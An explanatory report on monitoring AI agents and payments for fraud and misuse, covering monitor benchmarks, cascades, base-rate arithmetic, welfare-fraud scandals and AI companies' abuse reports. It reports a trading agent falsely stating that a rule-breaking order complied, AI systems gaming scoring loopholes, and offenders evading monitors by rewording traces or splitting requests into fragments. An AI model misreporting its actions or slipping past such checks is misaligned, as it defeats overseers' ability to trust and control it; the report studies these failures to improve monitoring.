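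Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, now has monitors for both content and actions. Anthropic scans the files, web pages and tool results that the agent reads, and the software adds a warning to any text that looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. A language model then judges each action before it runs. This division of work is sensible because the content monitor only has to add warnings, so a false alarm does little harm.

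Auto mode became the default in Claude Code on most plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the share of actions the monitor blocked stayed flat however long a session lasted. That is mildly reassuring, because a monitor might block a larger share of actions as the history it reads gets longer. But the block rate alone doesn't show whether the monitor blocks the right actions.

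Anthropic designed this monitor to catch dangerous actions that the user did not want, so it should suit the invoice case. In the phishing run, the user wants every harmful action, so an AI company needs another monitor that checks actions against the company's rules rather than the user's wishes.

### Flags that come too early

On split tasks, the monitors recognised nearly all the harmful traces but often flagged them before the harm window opened. The content monitor has the highest recall in the table and the worst timing. Its timing is poor largely because it scores the user's messages as well as the agent's, and often flags a harmful request one message before the agent acts on it. When Pramod and colleagues counted only its scores for the agent's messages, its share of flags inside the window rose from 17% to 41%, close to the action monitor's 43%.

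They also inspected 21 flags that came more than one message before the label. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting the phishing email, looking for a target's login details or building a profile of a private person. Two were on steps that were already harmful, where the label had been placed too late. The remaining flag did not correspond to anything harmful.

Most fraud investigators would want to know about a phishing email while it is still a draft. Early flags are a problem mainly for an AI company that wants to block the work automatically, because someone who trains staff to spot phishing will ask for the same draft. The company could monitor the agent more closely after an early flag and block it only when it tries to send the email. A monitor that scores poorly on the benchmark's timing measure could still work well for triggering that closer monitoring.

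Timing also depends on the threshold. The table uses the threshold that gave each monitor its best result, which nobody running a real service would know in advance. When Pramod and colleagues fixed the threshold beforehand on separate benign traces, the quote-based monitor's share inside the window fell from 50% to 38%, and the action monitor's fell from 43% to 21%, though recall hardly changed. With a slightly lower threshold, a monitor catches the same traces but raises many of its first flags earlier, during the preparation.

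### Requests that the agent refused

Each refusal trace is a copy of a harmful trace up to some point, where the agent declines to continue. In one version, the agent refuses instead of taking its first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count a flag on this version as a false positive because the agent never does anything harmful.

With most models, the monitors that judged actions flagged between 28% and 48% of these traces, well over the 10% limit. They gave the refusal itself a low score but had already flagged the trace during the preparation. The content monitor did worse, flagging between 82% and 99% with most models, and it typically scored the agent's refusal 8 or 9 out of 10. A message like "I can't continue, because this looks like fraud" confirms that the tasks have a malicious purpose, which is what the monitor was prompted to look for.

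Whether this is a mistake depends on what the alert is for. There is no need to interrupt an agent that has already stopped, but a person who was refused help with fraud may try again with another account. An AI company looking for offenders might therefore want many of these flags, though it would need to separate them from the cases in which its agent complied.

### Simulated traces and real offenders

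Monitors would probably score lower outside the benchmark, partly because one Gemma model wrote every trace. It was given the harmful goal beforehand, so it may have left clues that real traces lack. But when Pramod and colleagues regenerated 50 traces without telling Gemma the goal, the content monitor did about as well as before. Another language model, Claude Opus 5, labeled where the harm began in each split task. On a sample of 40, a model from a different company chose the same message 27 times, so the timing figures are rougher than the AUC figures.

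A more serious limit is that nobody in these traces is trying to fool the monitor. Pramod and colleagues warn that a good score shows only that a monitor is likely to catch unintentional abuse, not that it would catch a deliberate adversary. In a small experiment, they had a language model reword traces that a monitor had caught, with up to five attempts for each, and at most 5 of 40 traces then escaped. The action monitor, with its threshold set for the 10% limit, missed none of the 40 injections and one of the 40 split tasks.

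This is encouraging, but the experiment varied only the wording and kept the agent's actions the same. Real offenders can choose different actions. Pramod and colleagues cite studies in which the attacker could do this, and half or more of the attacks got past the monitor. The attacker in those studies was the agent itself, which may make evasion easier than it is for a person working through somebody else's agent. The figure for human offenders could lie anywhere between these results.

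### Judging trades instead of text

The Oxford traces contain a lot of text that explains what is going on. Financial records contain much less of it, and language models lose much of their advantage on them.

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 900 simulated stock-market records. The models saw each marked record with up to four neighbouring records on either side, and had to decide whether the marked one was part of a manipulation. The prompt briefly described five kinds of manipulation. The table shows F1 for the language models, a set of hand-written rules, and a logistic regression of the kind used above to score the £800 payment.

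| Manipulation | Language models | Hand-written rules | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash trading (one party buys and sells similar amounts) | 67–73% | 76% | 81% |
| Spoofing (large orders, cancelled before they execute) | 75–84% | 83% | 100% |
| Pump and dump (push the price up, then sell) | 37–71% | 52% | 77% |
| Churning (heavy trading with almost no net change) | 65–80% | 85% | 88% |
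| Marking the close (large trades near the end of a period) | 53–71% | 53% | 100% |
| All | 61–71% | 70% | 89% |

These scores are worse than they look, because F1 depends on the base rate and half of the 900 records were manipulative. A monitor that flagged every record would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%. GPT-6 Astra (61%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (62%) scored lower than that, and Claude Fable (70%) and Kimi K3 (71%) scored only slightly higher. Flagging everything would be useless in practice, whereas even Astra's alerts were right 63% of the time. But none of the four models was reliable enough to act on alone.

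Kimi and Fable have almost the same F1, but Kimi misses fewer manipulative records and raises many more false alarms. Kimi found 92% of the manipulative records at 60% precision, while Fable found 75% at 75% precision. These figures imply that Kimi flagged roughly six in ten innocent records and Fable one in four. The logistic regression found 90% of the manipulative records and flagged about one in ten innocent ones.

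Luo and colleagues give an example of a false alarm. One account churns, buying and selling 300 shares over and over. Amid these trades, a different account buys 29 shares and later sells 39. Kimi and DeepSeek flagged the 29-share purchase as manipulation, though the buyer had only traded at the same time as the churning account.

The comparison favours the logistic regression because it had learned from 900 labelled records, while the language models had no examples. The training records also came from the same templates as the test records, so its two perfect scores are probably partly due to regularities in the simulation. For marking the close, the correct answer depended on where the trading period ended, which the prompt didn't include. Unlike a language model with only a verbal description, a classifier can pick up hints about a hidden boundary from labelled examples.

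Lack of labelled examples doesn't explain everything, though, because the hand-written rules had none either and matched the best language models at almost no cost. When Luo and colleagues also gave the language models the same 17 numerical features that the logistic regression used, Fable's F1 fell by 3.5 points and the other three showed no clear change. A bank with labelled cases would do better to keep its classifier for transactions and use a language model for the messages and documents around them.

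Part of the language models' performance depended on account names. In one version of the test, the names hinted at the accounts' roles. When Luo and colleagues replaced them with neutral names, F1 fell by between 8 points (Astra) and 18 points (DeepSeek), although the trades were identical. The lower scores, which the table shows, are the better guide to real monitoring because offenders choose their own account names. Scores also depended on how the prompt was worded. One rearranged version lowered Fable's score by 8 points, and another raised it by 2.

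### When the agent explains itself

A monitor that reads an agent's trace also reads the agent's descriptions of its own actions, which may be wrong. Luo and colleagues let AI agents trade in a simulated market where software rejects any order that breaks a rule. In one case, an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that a price had risen 15.4%, beyond the daily limit of 10%. It submitted a sale at that price anyway and wrote that the order complied with all the rules.

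Luo and colleagues then took 256 orders from this agent, half of which the software had rejected, and asked the four language models whether each order should go through. When Fable saw only the rules, the account's state and the order, it wrongly accepted 8 of the 128 bad orders (6%). When the prompt also included the trader's explanation, it accepted 19 (15%). After they added an instruction to check the order against the cash, holdings and limits, it accepted 2 (under 2%). Fable never rejected a good order in any of the three versions, so the improvement didn't come from rejecting orders indiscriminately.

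Every version of the prompt included a general warning not to treat the trader's explanation as authoritative. This evidently did little to help Fable, but a list of specific things to check worked very well.

The other three models wrongly accepted between 12% and 20% of the bad orders, and neither the explanation nor the checklist clearly changed that rate, so the effect may be particular to Fable. However, the trader had not written its explanations to persuade a monitor. An offender who knew a monitor would read the trace could have an agent write more persuasive ones.

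All the wrong acceptances involved limits on cash, holdings or borrowing, which take some arithmetic to check. None involved the daily price limit or the ban on selling shares bought the same day. Ordinary software can do this arithmetic without error, and had already done so here. But when the prompt included the software's result, DeepSeek still accepted 14% of the orders the software had rejected. There is little reason to let a language model make the final decision on a rule that code can check.

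### Fewer misses, more false alarms

Changing the prompt often makes a monitor stricter without making it more accurate. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models on 3,010 answers and transcripts from AI systems, half of which contained misbehaviour such as insecure code, agreement with a user's false claim or cheating on a task. The benchmark covers misbehaviour by AI rather than misuse by people, but the monitor's job is similar. Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

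Yang and colleagues then required the monitor to quote evidence for its verdict. The share of misbehaviour that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fell from 15% to 7%, but its false-positive rate rose from 36% to 58%. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 also missed less misbehaviour but produced more false positives. Of the four models with detailed results, only Qwen3-14B improved on both measures. Yang and colleagues suggest that requiring evidence leads monitors to read too much into harmless text.

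This seems to be the opposite of what happened with Fable, where a stricter instruction had no such downside. The prompts may explain the difference. Whether an account has enough cash is a question with a definite answer, but a monitor told to find evidence of misbehaviour can always keep looking, and a long transcript will usually contain something it can quote.

Training a model to detect one kind of problem can make it worse at detecting others. Yang and colleagues trained a small version of Qwen3 on examples of secure and insecure code. Training reduced the share of insecure code it missed from 59% to zero, with a false-positive rate of 3%. But on programming tasks where an AI system had exploited a loophole in the instructions or the scoring, the share it missed rose from 49% to 86%. Even after training on all the available data, more than 150,000 examples, it missed 70% of these cases.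 The model had apparently learned what insecure code looks like and become worse at noticing anything else. Fraud classifiers also struggle to detect new schemes.

The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score better. *ReguSim* suggests that the trade-off remains, since Kimi K3 caught more manipulation than Fable but raised more than twice as many false alarms.

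### Keeping the cost down

In a conversation of 30 equally long messages, a monitor that rereads everything after each message processes 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 messages, while one that sees each message once processes 30. Doubling the length of the conversation roughly quadruples the rereading monitor's work. An AI company can reduce this work by storing intermediate results or by scoring only the agent's messages, but running a good language model on everything is still expensive.

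The usual solution is a cascade, in which a monitor that needs little compute scores all the activity and forwards the most suspicious part to one that needs much more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to face-detection software from 2001, which quickly discarded most of an image and concentrated its computation on the few places that might contain a face. It also cites a 2025 study in which a cascade kept most of a language model's accuracy while using little more compute than its first stage alone.

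That first stage was a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes text. The agent's model computes these numbers anyway, so a probe adds very little work. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that caught 93% of the harmful passages in agents' traces and flagged 5.4% of the harmless traces. It used far less computation than the language models it was compared with and was better at locating the harmful passage. The probe is specialised for cyberattacks, while those models were general-purpose, so the result may not carry over to fraud. Only someone who runs the agent's model can use a probe, so a bank or shop dealing with an offender's agent from outside cannot.

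A cascade can't catch what its first stage doesn't forward. *Escalate or Close* (2026) measured this effect for attacks on websites. A fast language model called Jev, working alone, caught 99% of attacks that try to reach files outside a site's public folders. Running Jev on ten million requests a day would cost about $93,000 a year. The cascades sent it only the 20% of traffic that their first stage rated most suspicious. The cascade caught 19% of the attacks when the first stage was a simple text model that had never seen this kind of attack in training, and 79% with a stronger first stage.

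The best first stage for these attacks was a set of rules that scored how unusual each request was, without being trained on any attacks. With it, the cascade caught 97% of them. But it caught only 29% of attempts to bypass a login, because the rules gave 80% of those attempts a score of zero, the same as most honest traffic. A fraudulent refund claim for a few yuan would also look ordinary to a simple first-stage monitor, which would never pass it to the language model that might have detected the fraud.

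## What happens when fraud is rare and the monitor is sometimes wrong?

Nearly all payments and claims are honest, so a monitor that wrongly flags even a small share of them can raise far more false alerts than true ones. How many more depends on the base rate (b), the monitor's recall (r) and its false-positive rate (f). Out of all payments, a share b × r are frauds that the monitor flags, and a share (1 − b) × f are honest payments that it flags. Precision is therefore:

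precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability.

### How rare fraud lowers precision

Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments a month, of which 1 in 1,000 is fraudulent. Its monitor has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 frauds, but also 99,900 of the 9,990,000 honest payments. Precision is 9,500 / 109,400, or 8.7%, so more than nine in ten alerts are wrong.

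| Base rate | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 9,500 | 999,000 | 0.94% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9,500 | 99,900 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 9,500 | 9,990 | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 95 | 999,990 | 0.0095% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 95 | 99,999 | 0.095% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.94% |

The 10% rows use the limit that Pramod and colleagues set for monitors in their benchmark. At that limit, a bank would have to review more than a hundred alerts to find one fraud, even with the higher base rate.

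Even if the monitor caught every fraud, its precision would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%. If 1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent, the monitor can flag at most about 1 in 1,050 honest payments for half of its alerts to be right. That limit falls to about 1 in 105,000 if 1 in 100,000 payments is fraudulent. Raising the alert threshold lowers the false-positive rate but also misses more frauds, and the bank can only estimate how many because it doesn't know about fraud that nobody flagged.

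An alert with a precision of 8.7% is still informative. A flagged payment is 87 times as likely to be fraudulent as the average payment, while only about 1 in 20,000 unflagged payments is fraudulent. An alert is therefore enough to justify a quick check, but not to close someone's account.

Precision improves quickly as the base rate rises. In the 2024 pilot of its Child Benefit search, HMRC matched a random sample of 200,000 claimants against airline data. The National Audit Office reports that HMRC opened enquiries into 3,656 claimants after its initial checks and judged 61% of them ineligible. These figures imply that the airline data wrongly matched about 1% of eligible claimants, the same false-positive rate as in the bank example. But 54% of the matched claimants HMRC investigated were ineligible, because at least 1.1% of the whole sample was ineligible.

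### Adding a second monitor

A bank can pass the alerts to a second monitor. If this one has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, it keeps 8,550 of the 9,500 true alerts and 1,998 of the 99,900 false ones. Precision rises from 8.7% to 81%, and the number of alerts falls to about 10,500. But the second monitor misses 950 frauds that the first had caught, so the combined recall is 85.5%. If only 1 payment in 100,000 is fraudulent, the same pair of monitors has a precision of 4%.

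The 81% figure is based on the assumption that the two monitors' errors are independent, meaning that the second monitor is as accurate on payments the first has flagged as on payments in general. This is often false. The honest payments that reach the second monitor are the unusual ones, such as a large deposit on a first car sent from a new phone, and the second monitor may flag them for the same reasons the first did. If it wrongly flags 30% of them instead of 2%, about 30,000 false alerts remain and precision falls to 22%.

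In the worst case, the second monitor removes none of the first monitor's false alerts. If it scored every honest payment, it would flag 2% of them, or 199,800, which could include all 99,900 honest payments that the first monitor wrongly flagged. Overlap matters less for the frauds. The ones the first monitor caught are probably more obvious, so the second may also flag more than 90% of them.

Two monitors' errors overlap most when both have learned from the same data, as Jagtiani and colleagues warned. Errors also overlap when a human reviewer sees the monitor's score and defers to it. A second check is most useful when it draws on different evidence, such as a phone call to the customer, who knows whether they are buying a car.

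### Where abuse is common

In some parts of a service, most activity is malicious. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, a press release from the streaming service Deezer, Wendel (2026) reports that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. To collect royalties, offenders upload music and use bots to play it. At a base rate of 85%, the bank's monitor would have a precision of 99.8%, or 98% if its false-positive rate were 10%.

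The 85% is a peak, and the share varied from month to month (Deezer, 2026). It counts the streams that Deezer's own tools flagged as fraudulent, so it includes any false alerts and leaves out any fraud the tools missed. Deezer estimated that 8% of streams across its whole catalogue were fraudulent.

AI-generated tracks account for only 1–3% of streams. Even at the top of both ranges, they would account for about a third of fraudulent streams, so most fraud involves other music, where the base rate is much lower. But the odds of fraud are up to 65 times as high for a stream of an AI-generated track as for the average stream. Deezer's AI-music detector therefore works much like the first of two monitors.

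High precision can also hide harm to innocent people. If Deezer treated every stream of an AI-generated track as fraudulent, up to 85% of its flags would be correct. But it would also flag every honest stream of those tracks, a false-positive rate of 100%, and the honest musicians who made them would lose their royalties. Deezer instead withholds royalties only for streams that it judges fraudulent. It leaves all fully AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations, so honest musicians who make them lose some listeners.

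### Choosing the threshold

How sure a bank should be before it stops a payment depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let M be the cost of letting a fraud through and F the cost of stopping an honest payment. If a payment has a probability p of being fraudulent, allowing it costs p × M on average, and stopping it costs (1 − p) × F. Stopping it is cheaper when:

p > F / (F + M)

If stopping an honest £800 payment costs the bank £20 in staff time and lost goodwill, the threshold is 20 / 820, or 2.4%. The earlier £800 payment to a new payee had a 4.3% chance of being fraudulent, so the bank should stop it. The bank in that example used a threshold of 10%, which makes sense only if a false alert costs about £89. For a 20-yuan fruit refund, a false alert may cost the platform more than the refund. The threshold would then be above 50%, which helps explain why platforms approve such claims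 automatically.

The rule works only if the scores are real probabilities. A language model's suspicion score of 7 out of 10 does not mean a 70% chance of fraud, so the bank would first have to find out what fraction of past cases with that score were malicious.

The cost of a miss is also uncertain. Jagtiani and colleagues cite a LexisNexis estimate that each dollar lost to fraud cost North American financial institutions $5.75 in total in 2025, including legal fees, staff and lost reputation. Using that multiple would lower the threshold for the £800 payment to 0.4%. This is probably too low, because the estimate is an average, and the bank would have to pay many of its fraud staff and lawyers whether or not it missed this payment.

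These costs may justify more alerts than the staff can review. At 15 minutes each, the 109,400 alerts in the bank example would take about 27,000 hours, or a month's work for about 170 people. A bank with 20 reviewers could handle about 12,800 a month. It could raise its threshold, or it could add the second monitor, which would leave 10,500 alerts if the monitors' errors really were independent.

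When reviewers don't have time to check every alert, the bank should rank alerts by expected loss rather than by probability alone. A 4.3% chance of losing £800 has an expected loss of about £34, while a 50% chance of losing £20 has an expected loss of £10. But this rule would leave the smallest frauds unreviewed, so the bank should add up related payments before ranking them.

Jagtiani and colleagues describe a hypothetical regional bank with 800 alerts a day, 90% of them false. Staff spend 15 minutes reviewing each alert, which adds up to 200 hours a day, or two and a half hours for every fraud they find. The bank then adds an AI assistant that groups related alerts, summarises each case and recommends whether to close it. This leaves staff with fewer than 400 alerts a day to review. Each takes nine minutes, for a total of less than 60 hours.

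The example assumes that the bank still finds essentially all the fraud it found before. A real bank would need to reopen a random sample of closed alerts to learn what the assistant had missed. Jagtiani and colleagues propose counting the confirmed frauds whose alerts the assistant had recommended closing, and returning to manual review if the assistant brings no improvement within four weeks.

### Delaying a payment

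A bank can also delay a suspicious payment while it checks. Jagtiani and colleagues argue that gaining time now matters more than slightly better predictions, because a scammer who impersonates an executive with a deepfake can sometimes get a transfer within 10 to 30 minutes of first contact. They propose that staff hold risky payments and call the requester on a number already on file. The call adds about three minutes, though they expect some large legitimate payments to take 15 to 20 minutes to verify.

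Suppose the delay costs the bank £2 in staff time and annoyance, and stops three-quarters of frauds. For an £800 payment, with the other costs as before, the average costs are:

| Chance of fraud | Allow | Delay | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £0.80 | £2.20 | £19.98 |
| 4.3% | £34.40 | £10.60 | £19.14 |
| 13% | £104.00 | £28.00 | £17.40 |

With these invented costs, delaying a payment is cheapest when the chance of fraud is between 0.3% and 8.2%. If the bank couldn't delay payments, it would have to block the one with a 4.3% chance of fraud, even though that payment is very probably honest.

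A delay helps only if the bank learns something from it. A customer whose account has been hijacked will tell the bank that the payment isn't theirs, but one who believes a scammer's story may well confirm it, so the call would probably stop fewer of those scams. Jagtiani and colleagues argue mostly from examples rather than from a trial of delays, so the three-quarters figure in the table could be far off. They also expect fraud operations to cost 10–15% more in the first six to twelve months, partly because of extra false alerts.

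For most bank customers, a false fraud alert means a short wait. Welfare agencies have sometimes stopped a family's income or demanded thousands in repayments because of a false alert, with little or no checking first.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Around 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a program called MiDAS to find and punish benefit fraud. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how it worked. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with the benefits that people claimed. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days on paper, MiDAS recorded the case as deliberate fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant indicated that any mistake was unintentional.

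The program then billed the claimant for repayment, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. If the claimant didn't pay, the agency could take the money from tax refunds and wages. One woman did not answer a questionnaire that the agency had posted to her online account after she stopped claiming. The agency charged her a $28,380 penalty on an alleged overpayment of $7,095.

Some of the discrepancies arose because the agency averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks and then lost their job appeared to earn $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including the eight when they were unemployed. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency attributes 72% of the reversals in one stage of its review to this averaging.

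The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency eventually reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. In *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the agency reported that it had reversed 85% of the findings made by the computer alone and 44% of those in which an investigator had taken part. An earlier error rate of 93%, reported by the Associated Press (2017), came from the first 22,427 cases it reviewed.

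The difference between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators helped, although they may also have received different kinds of cases. But 44% is still very high for findings that had passed two stages. This is probably because, according to the court, staff could decide cases with the same rules as the computer, so they would make many of the same errors.

In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. MiDAS was therefore much better at finding overpayments than the 85% suggests. But it could not judge intent, and honest mistakes are probably much more common than fraud, so a rule that treats every unexplained discrepancy as deliberate would have low precision even if all the wage data were right.

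The main fault lay with the agency's rules, which the agency alone controlled. The court remarked that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". A consulting firm had recommended that an examiner review the program's proposed decisions and that the questionnaire make clear that a reply was required, but the agency did neither. However, the firm had also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find people guilty of fraud.

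The agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later set out to refund $20.8 million. Michigan also banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval of a settlement for a further $20 million in compensation, more than eight years after the automatic findings stopped.

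The claimants' lawyers, Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers, say that more than 3,000 people can share the money. According to Legal News, the state's supreme court had limited the case to people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015, which excluded most of those affected. In the separate federal case, an appeals court cleared the agency's supervisors in 2023 because the claimants had not shown a violation of clearly established law, according to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*

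Michigan's unemployment agency later removed fraud controls from MiDAS during the pandemic, Bridge Michigan reports. WKAR's *Auditor General's report finds UIA overpaid nearly $4 billion in unemployment claims* (2021) describes how, in April 2020, the agency's leaders weighed quick payment against the risk of overpaying. The state auditor put the resulting overpayments at $3.9 billion. Not all of this was fraud, and people who had lost their jobs needed money fast. Still, the sum is nearly 200 times the MiDAS settlement, which is a strong argument for automated checks that refer cases to a person.

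### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) describes how the office stopped their benefits and demanded back everything they had ever received, sometimes over minor mistakes. Marriages broke up, people lost their homes, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families.

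The tax office used a model to score applications and select some for manual review. The government's analysis of those selections, published in its official record, Officiële Bekendmakingen, covers only 2014 to 2019, so the model probably came too late to explain the earlier accusations. Even so, the press often blames an algorithm for the accusations, as NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) does.

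The harsh practice of reclaiming years of benefits over a small error also came from the rules and the people who applied them, not from the risk score. DutchNews.nl (2020) reported that a parliamentary committee concluded ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had all played a part.

The model itself still caused harm. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which would have sent more of some groups' applications to manual review. Officials also added its scores to fraud investigations, although its main purpose was to select applications for review. A score that justified a closer look could therefore make someone seem guilty to an investigator. The available figures for the whole scandal don't show the model's error rate, because officials accused many parents for other reasons.

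Officials stopped using the model in November 2019, mainly for lack of staff. According to a letter to parliament, they needed their reviewers for a growing backlog of objections and complaints. The tax office shut the model down permanently in July 2020 because it did not meet the requirements of privacy law. The following year the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million. The violations listed in its decision, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), include keeping records of Dutch people's second nationality without a legal basis.

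The government took over or cancelled €887 million of parents' debts and arrears, and offered at least €30,000 to each recognised victim. It struggled to decide who qualified and how much more they were owed. In January 2025, an expert committee found that the compensation process fell short of what people may expect in a constitutional state (NL Times, 2025). In February 2026, some parents were still waiting for a final settlement of additional damages (Dutch Ministry of Finance, 2026).

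The compensation scheme seems to have had many false positives too. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) cites an investigation by the newspaper NRC, based on internal documents and seven people close to the process. If the count of about 20,000 parents is right, the ministry paid at least €600 million to people who were not victims.

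### Suspended Child Benefit in the UK

In 2025, HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 families based on a search of airline data. Nearly complete results in Marks (2026), a letter to MPs from HMRC's chief executive, show that about 14,400 of the families were eligible and 9,300, or 39%, were not. In Northern Ireland, which has a land border, 744 of the 826 flagged families were eligible, so nine in ten alerts were wrong, compared with about six in ten elsewhere.

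The employment check that HMRC dropped had been a good second stage, because payroll records have different gaps from flight records. After bringing back a simplified version in late October, HMRC restored 5,327 families' payments by mid-November. The National Audit Office also found that the Home Office had searched five years of travel data instead of the 12 months used in the pilot, so some alerts concerned absences that had ended before the child was born. HMRC noticed the longer search period only after the rollout had begun.

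HMRC says it did not automate any decisions, and that staff opened the enquiries and suspended the payments. If so, human involvement did little to protect families, because the process had staff suspend payments before asking any questions. Many families then received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. HMRC's internal auditors found that no senior official had clear responsibility for approving changes to the process.

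HMRC gained very little by suspending payments before families had replied. A month's Child Benefit is about £117 for one child and £195 for two, so giving the 9,300 ineligible families another month to reply would have cost roughly £1–2 million, compared with the £60 million that HMRC says the exercise saved. With that extra month, most of the eligible families might never have missed a payment. About 1,600 of them were still waiting for HMRC to confirm their eligibility at the end of December. HMRC apologised and backdated the payments, but by April 2026 it had paid a total of only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people.

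The case for using the travel data at all is stronger. HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday, so a payment that should have stopped can continue for years. A well-designed monitor can also spare most honest people a check. HMRC considered asking all claimants to confirm their eligibility regularly, but that would burden 6.9 million families. Its enquiries reached about 0.3% of them.

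HMRC restarted the search under its stricter rules in March 2026. By late July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650. Nearly half of the closed enquiries involved ineligible families. The final share may be higher, because in 2025 the ineligible cases generally took longer to close. HMRC still expects to save less than the £350 million it forecast in 2024.

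## What have AI companies caught on their own services, and what got through?

An AI company often never learns whether a suspicious conversation led to fraud, whereas a welfare agency can usually find out eventually whether a claimant was eligible. The company has to rely mostly on what offenders reveal while using its service. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish reports on offenders they have identified and banned, and Anthropic also describes cases where its safeguards failed.

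### From a flag to a ban

Investigations often start when an automated classifier blocks a request or flags an account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, gives an example. In May, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for virus research. Investigators then discovered a platform that gave researchers access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

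Investigators also look for signs that accounts are related, such as a shared payment method or synchronized requests. In one case, they linked about 70 seemingly independent news websites to a single Claude account run by a French advertising agency. The sites used the same hosting and had published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other.

Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations in its report through its own detection and investigations. It learned of the other two through tips from OpenAI and from a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner.

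Once investigators are confident, the company bans the accounts and uses what it learned to improve its classifiers. Anthropic also makes some suspicious users prove their identity, and bans those who don't. Banks improve their monitors in much the same way, but they also hear from customers who have lost money. Victims of AI-assisted scams rarely know which AI service the offender used, so AI companies have to improve their classifiers mostly with cases that their own staff and partners happen to notice.

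### Fake dating apps and romance scams

Anthropic's main fraud case is a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. About three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas that ran on Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas, about 2.36 million messages and at least 25,000 recipients. The recipients paid for messages with coins they bought in the app. The studio also hired real people to take video calls, which made the apps more convincing.

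The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. The studio told the personas never to admit to being automated, which is a clue, but an honest role-play app might also want its characters to stay in role. The deception was in the advertising, which wasn't part of the conversations, so even a monitor that read a whole conversation could have found little wrong with it.

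In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning mentioned the harm, sometimes after a user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but Claude stayed in the persona. A monitor could still have used these rare remarks. If it had flagged just one message in 10,000, the studio would have drawn about 236 flags in two weeks, which would stand out if Anthropic added them up across the studio's accounts.

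Anthropic banned the accounts, alerted the other AI companies whose models the studio was using, and gave details of the apps to Apple and Google. It gave no estimate of what the apps' users lost.

Anthropic's hacking cases include two more frauds. One offender ran a shop for stolen payment-card records and used Claude to develop it. Another group sold cheap access to what it claimed was Claude but was a different model, and the group's software stole the buyers' login details.

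OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam that also combined AI with human workers. A network that very probably operated from Cambodia advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist answered them first. Workers using ChatGPT then took over on Telegram and pressed the men to pay for a series of "missions", each more expensive than the last.

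This network's traces contained much more evidence than the dating-app studio's. Its workers used ChatGPT to translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and to write daily reports that listed each victim with a "kill" value, the sum they hoped to take at the end. One worker asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

The traces are less reliable evidence of how much the scammers took. They suggest that the network dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this, and scam workers may exaggerate when reporting to a supervisor. The evidence is stronger for a second network, which posed as law firms that recover money for scam victims, because the FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms have warned the public about it.

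Offenders who use a chatbot for every part of their business are probably the easiest to catch. The dating-app studio, by contrast, gave Claude only the part of the job that looked harmless.

### Requests that got through

Claude was better at refusing openly malicious requests than at recognising parts of a larger plan. An Iranian offender used free accounts to develop malware and fake login pages to target people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests. When the offender broke the work into fragments and spread them over later, smaller sessions, Anthropic says its safeguards "performed less consistently", but it gives no figure.

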